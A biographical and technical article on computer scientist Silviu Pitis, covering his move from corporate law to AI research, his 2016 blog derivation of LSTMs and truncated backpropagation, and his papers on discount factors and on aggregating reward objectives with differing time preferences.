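# Silviu Pitis: career and research on rewards and preferences

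## Career from law to computer science

Silviu Pitis is a computer scientist who studies how to specify the goals and rewards of artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue an objective. He entered the field after earning business and law degrees and working as a corporate lawyer in New York. He completed his doctorate at the University of Toronto, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The University of Michigan announced in *CSE welcomes six new faculty* that he would join its Computer Science and Engineering division as an assistant professor in fall 2026.

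On his homepage, Pitis describes his main interest as the "normative design of general purpose artificial agency". "Normative" here means concerned with what ought to be the case. Pitis asks what goal an agent should have, and what mathematical form that goal should take, if the agent is to handle many kinds of task and benefit society. Much other research on AI agents takes the goal as given and looks for better ways to reach it. He has pursued these questions mostly in reinforcement learning and, more recently, in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

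Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The University of Washington's *CSE 579* course covers its use in video games, robotics and language models. The reward function defines the agent's task by assigning a number to what it does in each situation. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives a day of play a reward of 0.5 under one reward function and a day of work 0.3 under another. The discount factor is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. He sets it at 0.5 for play, which people mostly enjoy in the moment, and at 0.9 for work, whose benefits come later anyway. Today, then, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, and for a day one week off the figures are about 0.004 and 0.14. Someone with these values would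 rather play today and work next week. A preference model predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, for example which of two draft emails asking the boss for a day off. If it scores each draft separately, it is a reward model. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) turn scores into predictions with the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person picks the first draft, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Developers can then train a language model to write high-scoring answers, using the reward model in place of a hand-written reward function.

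### From law to machine learning

Pitis's first degree was a Bachelor of Business Administration from the Schulich School of Business in Toronto, according to the Vector Institute. He then attended Harvard Law School, where he was a fellow at the Olin Center, which supports work that applies economics to law. On an earlier version of his homepage, he dated his law degree to 2014 and wrote that he had been "a fairly successful online poker player" before becoming a lawyer. After law school, he worked on big corporate transactions in the New York office of Kirkland & Ellis, a large law firm.

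The University of Toronto wrote in *What do we want AI to optimize for?* (2024) that Pitis had "just graduated" from Harvard in the summer of 2015. His own date of 2014 is safer, but the two are easy to reconcile, since a 2014 graduate would still have been a new lawyer a year later.

That summer, according to the university, repetitive administrative tasks at the firm were overwhelming him. He enrolled in a course on machine learning and neural networks to find out whether AI could automate parts of his job. A neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, so nobody has to write out the rules. This appealed to Pitis, who told the university that he had always felt human intuition was missing from computer programming. AI had seemed impossible to him because people do not follow rules when they think, but "think in approximate terms". Neural networks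 offered that kind of approximation, and he thought they could do powerful things when combined with systems built on logic.

He left the law and took a master's degree in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology. By 2016 he was also writing blog tutorials at R2RT on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The earliest of the selected papers on his homepage, which he wrote alone, appeared in 2019 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It is about the discount factor and uses decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options. Economists use decision theory more than most computer scientists do, so his earlier training may have influenced his choice of method, though that is a guess.

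### Doctorate, teaching and thesis

Pitis did his doctorate at Toronto under Jimmy Ba, who co-invented Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. His busiest year for publications was 2020, when he had a paper at each of the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Two of these papers also won workshop awards, one for best paper at a workshop on adaptive and learning agents and the other for outstanding paper at a workshop on object-oriented learning.

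That fall he was also a course instructor for Introduction to Machine Learning (CSC 311), with Roger Grosse, Chris Maddison and Juhan Bae. The course, which the university was running online for the first time, is the only teaching he lists on his homepage.

As a student, Pitis received a doctoral scholarship from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a research grant from the Vector Institute, an Ontario Graduate Scholarship and a scholarship from the University of Toronto. He also held a graduate fellowship from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society at the university. Near the end of his doctorate, OpenAI gave him a grant for his research on aligning AI systems with human values.

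The thesis dates from March 2025. Pitis (2025), in *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making*, starts from the difficulty that realistic goals and environments are too complicated to describe whole, and proposes to represent them as sums of smaller parts. ("Sequential decision making" covers any problem in which one choice affects the next, as moves do in chess.) He applies the idea in three ways:

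- Under "axiomatic task specification", he lays down a few basic conditions on preferences and derives from them what form a reward function has to take.
- Under "causal task structures", he models separately those parts of an environment that do not affect one another at a given moment. Recombining the parts yields training data for situations the agent has never met, and in his experiments this let an agent solve a task it had not seen before.
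- Under "task space geometry", he treats possible goals as points in a space. One method there helps an agent decide which goals to practise while it explores, and the other measures how far apart two goals are, where the way there may be longer than the way back.

Six of the eight selected papers on his homepage belong to these themes. The other two are about language models, which he took up late in the doctorate and which are not among the thesis's themes. Pitis is modest about what the thesis achieves, conceding that aligning general-purpose systems, which means getting them to pursue what people want, "may ultimately prove intractable". He presents structure as a way to make progress on the problem.

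### Collaborators

Pitis wrote both axiomatic papers, from 2019 and 2023, alone. Nearly all his other listed work is joint, and a few co-authors appear more than once.

Ba supervised the doctorate and co-wrote three of the eight papers, two on goals in reinforcement learning and one on evaluating language models. Harris Chan and Pitis are joint lead authors of the two papers on goals, both from 2020. In one, they designed neural networks whose estimates of distance always respect the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly to a place is never longer than going through another place first. In the other, their agents set themselves practice goals in areas they had rarely reached, and learned to navigate mazes and move blocks with a fraction of the experience that earlier methods needed.

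Pitis worked with Elliot Creager and Animesh Garg on the causal side of the thesis, in papers from 2020 and 2022. Their method creates more data from limited recorded experience by splitting it into independent parts and combining those parts in new ways. Ajay Mandlekar joined them for the second paper, which extended the method to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan or train with it.

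Pitis worked with Michael Zhang, Ba, Blair Yang, Fuyang Cui, Keiran Paster and Pashootan Vaezipoor on what they call report cards. In a report card, a language model briefly summarizes how another model behaves on a topic, including its strengths and weaknesses. This gives a reader more information than a single test score.

Pitis wrote the 2024 preference paper with three researchers from outside Toronto: Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University, and Nicolas Le Roux and Alessandro Sordoni, who both held positions at Microsoft Research and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Pitis listed Microsoft Research as a second affiliation. The four built a collection of more than 20,000 paired examples in which added information about what the user wants reverses which answer is judged better, and used it to test whether existing models take such information into account. According to the University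 of Toronto, Pitis has also had research partners at Google, NVIDIA and Stanford.

### Vector Institute and Michigan

After his doctorate, Pitis became a CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow at the Vector Institute. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds research chairs and fellowships in AI. He worked with Sheila McIlraith, who holds one of those chairs at Vector and whose safety research CIFAR profiled in *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute* (Vollick, 2023). The Vector Institute describes the research he did with her only in general terms, as the design, evaluation and alignment of general-purpose agents, particularly agents with multiple objectives. None of the selected papers on his homepage lists McIlraith as a co-author, so it is less clear what they worked on together than it is for his collaborations as a student.

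Michigan announced his appointment while he was still at Vector. He was one of six new faculty members in the announcement and one of three due to start in fall 2026, along with Daniel Adler, who works on AI for health, and Gabriel Poesia, who works on AI for formal reasoning. The university highlighted Pitis's background in computer science, law and economics. Pitis used his homepage to invite applications from doctoral students who wanted to start with him that fall.

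In spring 2026, the University of Michigan's electrical engineering and computer science directory, *All EECS Faculty and Staff (print version)*, already listed Pitis as adjunct faculty. Poesia had the same label, so it was probably a placeholder for people who had signed an offer but not yet started. By June, Pitis described his Vector fellowship in the past tense on his homepage but still called himself an "incoming" assistant professor at Michigan.

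## The 2016 blog posts on recurrent networks

The recurrent networks that Pitis wrote about in 2016 were then a standard tool for text. At each step, often one word or character, such a network updates a list of numbers, its state, and passes it on to the next step. After "the cat sat", the state has to hold whatever later steps will need to know about those three words. In the simplest or "vanilla" version, the new state sₜ depends on the previous state and the current input xₜ:

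sₜ = φ(W sₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Training adjusts the weights W and U and the constants b, which are the same at every step. The function φ squashes its input. A common choice is tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

Few people used the vanilla recurrent network for serious work. Most of the state-of-the-art application papers covered in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a more complicated design from 1997. A newcomer could run an LSTM by calling a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, but WildML's *RNNs in Tensorflow* warned that the official site did not document all of this well. When Pitis first encountered LSTMs, he did not understand why they worked. He set out to derive them on his blog, R2RT.

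### Why a vanilla network forgets

R2RT's *Written Memories* (2016), dated 26 July, includes a short proof that a vanilla network can lose track of its past. Suppose two copies of a network receive the same inputs from time t on, but their states at time t differ by Δsₜ. Multiplying by W changes the length of this difference by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any list of numbers. The inputs and constants cancel. Next comes φ, which acts on each number separately. By the mean value theorem, φ multiplies the gap between two numbers by its slope at some point between them, so if the slope never exceeds γ, the gap grows by a factor of γ at most. Putting the two together and repeating for k steps gives

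|Δsₜ₊ₖ| ≤ (γ‖W‖)ᵏ · |Δsₜ|

When γ‖W‖ is below 1, the difference shrinks exponentially. If γ‖W‖ is 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the difference is left after 50 steps. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so a tanh network always forgets this way if ‖W‖ is below 1. A larger ‖W‖ allows differences to survive or even explode, but guarantees neither. Pitis credits essentially the same proof to Pascanu and colleagues (2013), who stated it for infinitesimally small changes.

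The same shrinkage hinders training. Backpropagation, the standard training method, passes each error backwards through the steps to work out how to adjust the weights. The adjustments it computes, called gradients, vanish as the signal travels back. Every step shares the same weights, so the adjustments from all steps are added together, and those from recent steps outweigh those from earlier ones. Pitis measured the effect for another post, *Styles of Truncated Backpropagation*. In his figures, which also appear in 沐雨浥尘's Chinese translation, *【译】不同的截断反向传播* (2017), the signal shrinks about threefold per step, or by a factor of nearly two billion over 19 steps. He used an untrained network with only four numbers in its state, so the exact rate is not much of a guide to trained networks.

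On R2RT, Pitis also uses the bound to choose the weights' starting values. Ideally, W would stretch every direction by a factor of exactly 1. Pitis settles for columns with an average length of 1, drawing each weight uniformly from between −√(3/n) and √(3/n), where n is the size of the state. For a state of 250 numbers, the limits are about ±0.11. This matches an existing method, Xavier-Glorot initialization. The argument has a gap, because a large random matrix of this kind still stretches some directions by a factor of nearly 2 and shrinks others almost to zero.

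Vanilla recurrent networks have another problem besides vanishing gradients. Because φ is nonlinear, they cannot copy their state unchanged from one step to the next, even when there is no new input. Old information gets distorted at each step, so the network has to learn to decode it as well as keep it.

### Building the LSTM

Pitis derives the LSTM from the idea that writing a message down protects it from garbling. The network adds a change to its previous state, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + Δsₜ, instead of recomputing the whole state. An element that receives no change stays the same, and an error signal passes back through the addition at full size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same mechanism as a memory cell connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1.

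Addition alone works badly. The weights are random when training starts, so the network scribbles on every part of its state at every step, after reading every part to decide what to scribble. The LSTM therefore has gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each element of the state, which the network computes from the previous state and the current input. The read gate oₜ sets how much of the old state the network consults when it proposes a change cₜ. The write gate iₜ sets how much of the proposal goes in. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old state stays, so that, confusingly, a value of 1 means forgetting nothing. With ⊙ for multiplying element by element, the R2RT prototype is:

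cₜ = tanh(W(oₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁) + U xₜ + b)

sₜ = fₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ cₜ

If an element is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the write gate is 0.4 and the proposal is −0.5, the element's new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.52. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, the old problem would return, with only 0.5% left after 50 steps, but the network can learn to keep the gate near 1 for elements that need to be preserved.

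The prototype usually fails in practice because its writes can add up without limit. With the forget gate at 1 and a steady write of 0.5, an element that starts at 0 reaches 15 after 30 steps, and values that large leave the gates stuck near 0 or 1. Pitis cites a comparison of eight LSTM variants by Greff and colleagues (2015), in which a design much like his prototype performed worst.

Pitis offers three ways to keep the state within bounds. The simplest, rescaling it at every step, did slightly better than ordinary LSTMs in his preliminary tests, though he gives no figures.

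Another is to tie the forget gate to the write gate by setting fₜ = 1 − iₜ. The update becomes

sₜ = (1 − iₜ) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ cₜ

This is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues had introduced in 2014. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the proposal. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the average does too. However, the two weights can no longer be chosen independently, because they must sum to 1. In the example above, writing 40% of the proposal now means keeping only 60% of the old value, which gives 0.28 instead of 0.52. Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) had called the GRU hard to justify. Pitis disagreed, and his derivation is a fair reply because each step solves a specific problem.

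The last option leaves the stored state alone and squashes a copy of it whenever another part of the network reads it. Pitis calls the result the pseudo LSTM. It is nearly the standard LSTM, which differs in three respects:

- **Late reading:** the standard LSTM writes before it reads, so it proposes changes using a read gate from the step before. Pitis compares this to "day trading based on yesterday's news".
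- **Filtered gates:** the gates see only the part of the state that the read gate lets through.
- **Filtered output:** the read gate also filters what the network outputs.

### The test of eight variants

Pitis tested every combination of these differences on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that TensorFlow's tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks* calls a popular benchmark, small and relatively fast to train on. The networks had one layer and a state of 250 numbers, and learned to predict the next word. He ran each variant five times at each of four learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. The table gives each variant's average loss on held-out text at its best learning rate, with 95% confidence intervals; a lower loss is better.

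| Differences from the pseudo LSTM | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (pseudo LSTM) | 387.2 ± 0.8 |
| Late reading | 388.6 ± 1.0 |
| Filtered gates | 386.0 ± 0.8 |
| Filtered output | 408.7 ± 1.7 |
| Late reading, filtered gates | 388.7 ± 0.6 |
| Late reading, filtered output | 407.9 ± 4.3 |
| Filtered gates, filtered output | 396.3 ± 1.9 |
| All three (standard LSTM) | 396.2 ± 1.6 |

Filtering the output caused nearly all of the increase in loss, and filtering the gates as well reversed about half of it. Late reading, which Pitis had mocked, had little effect. The pseudo LSTM with filtered gates had the lowest loss at all four learning rates. Its loss was only slightly lower than the plain pseudo LSTM's, and their intervals overlap, but it was about 10 lower than the standard LSTM's, a difference well outside the intervals. The plain pseudo LSTM was also more sensitive to the learning rate. At the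 highest rate its loss was 433.7, far worse than the standard LSTM's.

Pitis's results show that the usual arrangement of the LSTM is not the only one that works, and that it was not the best one on this dataset. One small dataset is too little evidence that the new variant is better in general. Pitis also used a single layer and left out dropout, a common guard against learning the training text too closely. For each run he reported the lowest loss on the held-out text at any point in training, which makes every variant look slightly better than it is. The variants might rank differently on a task that depends on longer memory.

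### Two ways to cut off the error signal

Those networks were all trained with truncated backpropagation, which sends errors back only a limited number of steps. On a sequence of 10,000 steps, sending the last error all the way back takes a lot of computation and achieves very little because of vanishing gradients. *Styles of Truncated Backpropagation* compares two ways of truncating.

For a 6-step sequence with backpropagation limited to 3 steps, what Pitis calls the "true" style sends each error back over 3 steps wherever that much history exists, so the errors at steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 all go back the full 3 steps. TensorFlow instead split the sequence into two blocks of 3 and did not send errors from one block to the other. Only the errors at steps 3 and 6 then went back the full 3 steps, and the error at step 4 stayed at that step. Pitis's code still carries the state from one block to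 the next, so the network can use older information but gets no training signal about how to store it.

He compared the two styles on the Penn Treebank again, this time with a vanilla network that had a state of 100 numbers. The losses below, from 沐雨浥尘's translation, are averages per word, so they are on a different scale from those in the LSTM test.

| Cut | Style | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0003 |
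|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | True | 5.12 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| 5 steps | TensorFlow | 5.21 | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| 10 steps | True | 5.07 | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| 10 steps | TensorFlow | 5.15 | 5.03 | 5.05 |
| 20 steps | True | 5.05 | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| 20 steps | TensorFlow | 5.11 | 4.99 | 5.08 |
| 40 steps | TensorFlow | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.15 |

At the best learning rates, the true style led by 0.03 at 5 and 10 steps but had no lead at 20. Pitis concluded that TensorFlow's blocks do not really carry errors back the full n steps, and advised using blocks appreciably longer than n to get n steps. He saw little point in building an efficient version of the true style, since it would take about as much computation as sending errors back through an entire longer block, which did slightly better.

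The arithmetic alone supports the advice, because the average error in a block of 20 steps is backpropagated through only about half the block. The experiment gives weaker support, because Pitis's code ran each setting once, which leaves it unclear how much of a 0.03 gap is due to chance, and because TensorFlow's style did better at every truncation length at the lowest learning rate.

After publishing, Pitis found that Williams and Peng had already described a cross between the two styles in 1990, and he added a note about their experiment to his post. They had compared propagating errors back h steps after every step with propagating them back 2h steps after every h steps, and found the success rates "essentially identical". Their second schedule carries every error back at least h steps, which plain blocks of 2h steps do not, so their result supports his advice but does not quite test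 it.

### Readers and later work

The posts spread mostly through other people's websites. Alibaba Cloud's developer site carries a copy of R2RT's LSTM post, and the Chinese translation of the truncation post includes its code and results. Neither names Pitis. Academic citations of the posts are harder to find.

On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, James D recommended the truncation post to someone who had asked about the same choice. He warned that the results were for a simple network and that an LSTM would probably benefit from much longer blocks. But he misread the 1990 finding to mean that separate blocks of h steps work as well as going back 2h steps.

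Researchers later studied the question more thoroughly. De Boom, Demeester and Dhoedt (2018), in *Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice*, compared several training schemes across datasets and found that carrying the state from one block to the next, as Pitis had done, often made training unstable, depending on the dataset. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, warned that training does not converge if backpropagation is cut off after too few steps, and designed a method that adjusts the cutoff during training. Their experiments used the 1990 schedule of going back twice as far as the gap between updates. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) analyses the error caused by cutting off context both before and after the steps in question.

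Transformers, which look back at earlier words directly instead of through a running state, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling. The LSTM's additive update is still used, however. Pitis pointed out in 2016 that residual networks, which won an image recognition contest in 2015, similarly add a change at each layer, and transformers do too. New recurrent designs also continue to appear, such as Mamba (2023), one of many listed in Gwern's *‘RNN’ directory*.

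## Reinforcement learning research and the form of rewards

On his blog, Pitis asked how a network learns a given task, usually predicting the next word. In two later papers, from 2019 and 2023, he asked how to specify a task.

The usual way is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect:

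V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E means the average over random outcomes. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that one can also read γ as the probability that the task continues for another step.

"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened earlier. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) give the non-Markovian example of a diner who wants dessert, but only after the main course. The reward for dessert then depends on the past, unless the state records whether the main course has come. Markovian rewards are popular largely because they are easy to compute with, since the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the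 value of the next state. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) traces much of their history to this convenience rather than to the range of goals they can express.

### A discount that varies

Convenience is a poor reason to think that a fixed discount suits every goal. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that no fixed discount fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Suppose its designer values some of its options like this:

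| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 |
| Start on middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on high, jump down at each step | 70 |
| Start on high, wait one step, then jump down | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |

Waiting a step on the middle path earns that path's reward plus γ times 80. This must total 70, so the reward is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward on the high path is 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward times 1/(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever γ is. But the designer values it at 50 less. Allowing the discount to differ between paths removes this contradiction. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path, with 25 and 0.5 on the high path, give every number in the table.

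Pitis made these utilities up and offers no story about why anyone would hold them. What he needs is a standard by which they count as rational. He applies it to "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. Finished histories would not do, because a driver who sped home safely has a good history and a bad policy. He assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on what happened before, and then lays down seven axioms:

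1. Nobody prefers a first option to a second and also the second to the first.
2. If a first option is not better than a second, and the second is not better than a third, then the first is not better than the third.
3. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better (independence).
4. If one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle one, and some other gamble loses to it (continuity).
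5. Two policies that lead to exactly the same behaviour from a given state are equally good there.
6. Before taking an action, the agent ranks plans for afterwards just as it will rank them once it has acted (dynamic consistency).
7. Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets closer and closer in value to never switching, as n grows.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function, and that function is fixed except for its zero point and its unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dynamic consistency then does most of the work. The agent's utilities before an action and after it must rank all plans, and all gambles between plans, in the same way. Two such scales can differ only by multiplying and adding, so for any state s, action a and later plan,

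U(before) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(after)]

The amount added is the reward and the multiplier is the discount. No axiom requires the multiplier to be the same for every state and action, or to stay below 1. The seventh axiom requires only that discounting outweigh any multipliers above 1 in the long run.

Pitis shows that a discount above 1 can still give finite utilities, though it can no longer be the probability that the task continues. Suppose that each step on the high path now carries a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path, where the agent can get at most 80, and that the discount for staying high is 1.2. The utility U of trying to stay is then 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. An endless walk on the high path would have infinite value, but the agent is certain to slip eventually. Earlier economists had ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that every sequence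 of events, even an impossible one, has a bounded utility. Pitis replies that impossible sequences, such as a chess player making the same opening move forever, need not be given a value.

Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, there is exactly one MDP whose best policy and best values match the true utilities. An agent that finds the best policy therefore loses nothing by using a fixed discount, but one that falls short, as real agents usually do, may rank its remaining options wrongly. In the cliff example, a fixed discount gets the best plan from every path right but reverses the two bad ones. The paper has no experiment measuring how often such reversals occur, and Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences between prospects. Martha White had already proposed a varying discount in 2017 on practical grounds, and Pitis supplied a reason to think it rational.

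### Combining objectives with different discounts

If each goal can have its own discount, an agent with several goals has to reconcile them. Pitis's 2023 paper on aggregation addresses this problem. It keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, both for each objective and for the combination, and adds Pareto indifference, which means that two plans that are equally good on every objective are equally good overall. Two technical conditions also require that the method of combination work for any rational set of objectives and that each objective affect the result.

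No Markovian combination satisfies all of these when the discounts can differ. The proof builds on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Suppose two plans for what to do after an action tie on objective 1 but differ by D on objective 2. Before the action, the overall difference between the plans is w₂γ₂D if each objective is discounted and then added, and w₂γD if the objectives are added first and the total is discounted by γ, the combination's discount. These must be equal, so γ equals γ₂. Two plans that tie on objective 2 show in the same way that γ equals γ₁. The objectives must therefore have the same discount, in which case a weighted sum works.

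For example, suppose objective A has a discount of 0.9, objective B has a discount of 0.5, and both start with a weight of 1. At step 2, the agent must choose between 1 unit for A and 3 units for B. At step 0, the unit for A is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the three for B are worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent plans to choose A. But if it resets both weights to 1 at step 2, it compares 1 with 3 and chooses B. It would also switch to B if it reset the weights at step 1, when A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1.5.

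The agent can fix this by keeping track of past discounts, multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount after each step. By step 2 the weights are 0.81 for A and 0.25 for B. The agent compares 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 with 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, the same values as at the start, so it keeps to its plan. The reward is now non-Markovian, because three units for B count for less at step 2 than at step 0. But the agent does not have to store its whole history. Adding each objective's current weight to the state makes the reward Markovian again, so ordinary algorithms apply.

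The rule also prevents the procrastination in the earlier work-and-play example. Working every day is worth 3.00 to the person, playing every day is worth 1.00, and playing today and then working every day after is worth 3.20, so the best plan is to play just once. Without memory, though, the person faces the same choice each day and keeps playing, which is the worst of the three plans. Under the new rule, after one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 2.70 and playing one more day before working is worth 2.68, so the person starts working.

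A drawback of this approach is that the most patient objective eventually dominates. Each step multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 0.5/0.9, so after ten steps B would have to offer about 357 units to match one unit for A. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, which cites the 2023 paper and considers an agent that serves several people by maximizing the sum of their discounted rewards. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For $1 million each, they can expand it and earn $6 million a year each from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The sum of their discounted rewards is 13.0 if they expand at once, 13.5 if they never do, and 14.1 if they wait two years.

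An agent that looks only at the current state cannot follow a plan such as "wait two years", so it needs memory, though only a counter. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, as long as the discounts are not too close together, an algorithm can find the best strategy of this kind in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a memoryless strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. This strengthens Pitis's case, because leaving out memory gives a worse strategy that is no easier to compute.

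### Is one number enough?

Pitis's theorem is relevant to a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and wrote that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and "different trade-offs over time".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents need a separate reward for each objective. They argue that a weighted sum cannot select certain compromises. If three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives, then with any positive weights that add up to 1, the compromise gets 4 and the better of the extremes gets at least 5. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when its priorities change, and that building general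 AI around a single number risks unsafe behaviour. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis more broadly and argues that maximizing reward does not explain learning, perception or language.

Pitis's objection is narrower than either. He accepts weighted sums. By the independence axiom, someone who prefers the 4-and-4 plan to both extremes must also prefer it to a coin toss between them, although the toss averages 5 on each objective. That is hard to defend if the scores measure utility. He rejects only weights that stay fixed over time when the discounts differ. His remedy still gives the agent one number at each step, so the theorem does not refute Silver and colleagues. It shows that their two examples, combining objectives and trading off over time, are harder to achieve together than separately. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary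 Light* (2025) criticizes scalar reward but similarly concedes that having many drives does not by itself defeat the idea, because the state can account for weights that change with context.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which builds partly on Pitis's 2019 paper, gives the exact condition for a reward to be Markovian. If preferences over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a scalar reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. It is Markovian only if a fifth condition also holds, that putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference between their values by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The A-and-B example violates this condition because the option for B is worth 2 more at step 2 but 0.06 less from step 0, so the factor would have to be negative.

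Other researchers had found goals that Markovian rewards cannot express. David Abel and colleagues gave examples in 2021, such as wanting an agent to take opposite actions in two states, regardless of which action it takes in which state. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate covered several other kinds of goal in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). The difficulty in those cases comes from the goal itself, while in Pitis's work it comes from adding together objectives that are each Markovian.

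### Which axiom to reject

One way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that the method must work for objectives whatever their discount rates. If there were a correct rate at which to discount the future, an agent could apply it to everyone and the conflict would disappear. Pitis raises this possibility and leaves it open. Applying one rate to everyone would mean overriding what impatient people want, and nobody has said convincingly what the correct rate is.

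Another option is to drop the continuity assumption. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that rewards in a single MDP then become ordered lists, in which a later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie. This suits a designer who would not give up any safety for speed, but most objectives allow such trade-offs.

Dynamic consistency is the axiom most open to challenge, and Pitis's own paper contains the strongest argument against it. The axiom makes sense for one person with a plan, but over long periods it binds later generations to the preferences of whoever set the initial weights. He therefore proposes "historical discounting", which moves the weights back at each step towards those that people currently hold, with a parameter η between 0 and 1 controlling how slowly they move.

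He tests this on a procrastinator who gradually comes to want to play only about once every ten days. With η at 1, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η at 0.9, it forgets a little. It plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which lowers the value only slightly, to 3.105. With η at 0, it plays for five days before settling into the same rhythm, and the value falls to 2.635. This is only one toy problem, however, and Pitis does not say how to choose η. He also leaves open what discount the combination should have, which he calls a normative question.

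Klassen and colleagues move further from Pitis's axioms. They suggest that an agent might satisfy different people at different times, for example by booking restaurants for five friends so that each gets a favourite often enough. Such an agent also needs memory, but uses it to track who has been served rather than past discounts. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main methods for multiple objectives still cannot handle effects over different timescales within one problem when benefits do not simply add up. Pitis's weights do not solve this problem, because they rely on adding.

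### Joint work on data and goals

In their 2020 and 2022 papers, Pitis and his co-authors mostly took the reward as given and tried to help agents learn more from limited experience.

Counterfactual data augmentation, or CoDA (2020), relies on the fact that most things in a scene do not affect one another at most moments. Two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table move independently until they collide. If an agent has recorded two such moments, it can combine the first ball's movement from one with the second ball's from the other to make a new example that obeys the same physics. With three independent parts, 1,000 recorded moments allow up to a billion combinations. It is hard to know when parts are independent, so Pitis, Creager and Garg trained a neural network to infer this from the data. Agents learned better with the added examples, including on robot tasks with movable objects.

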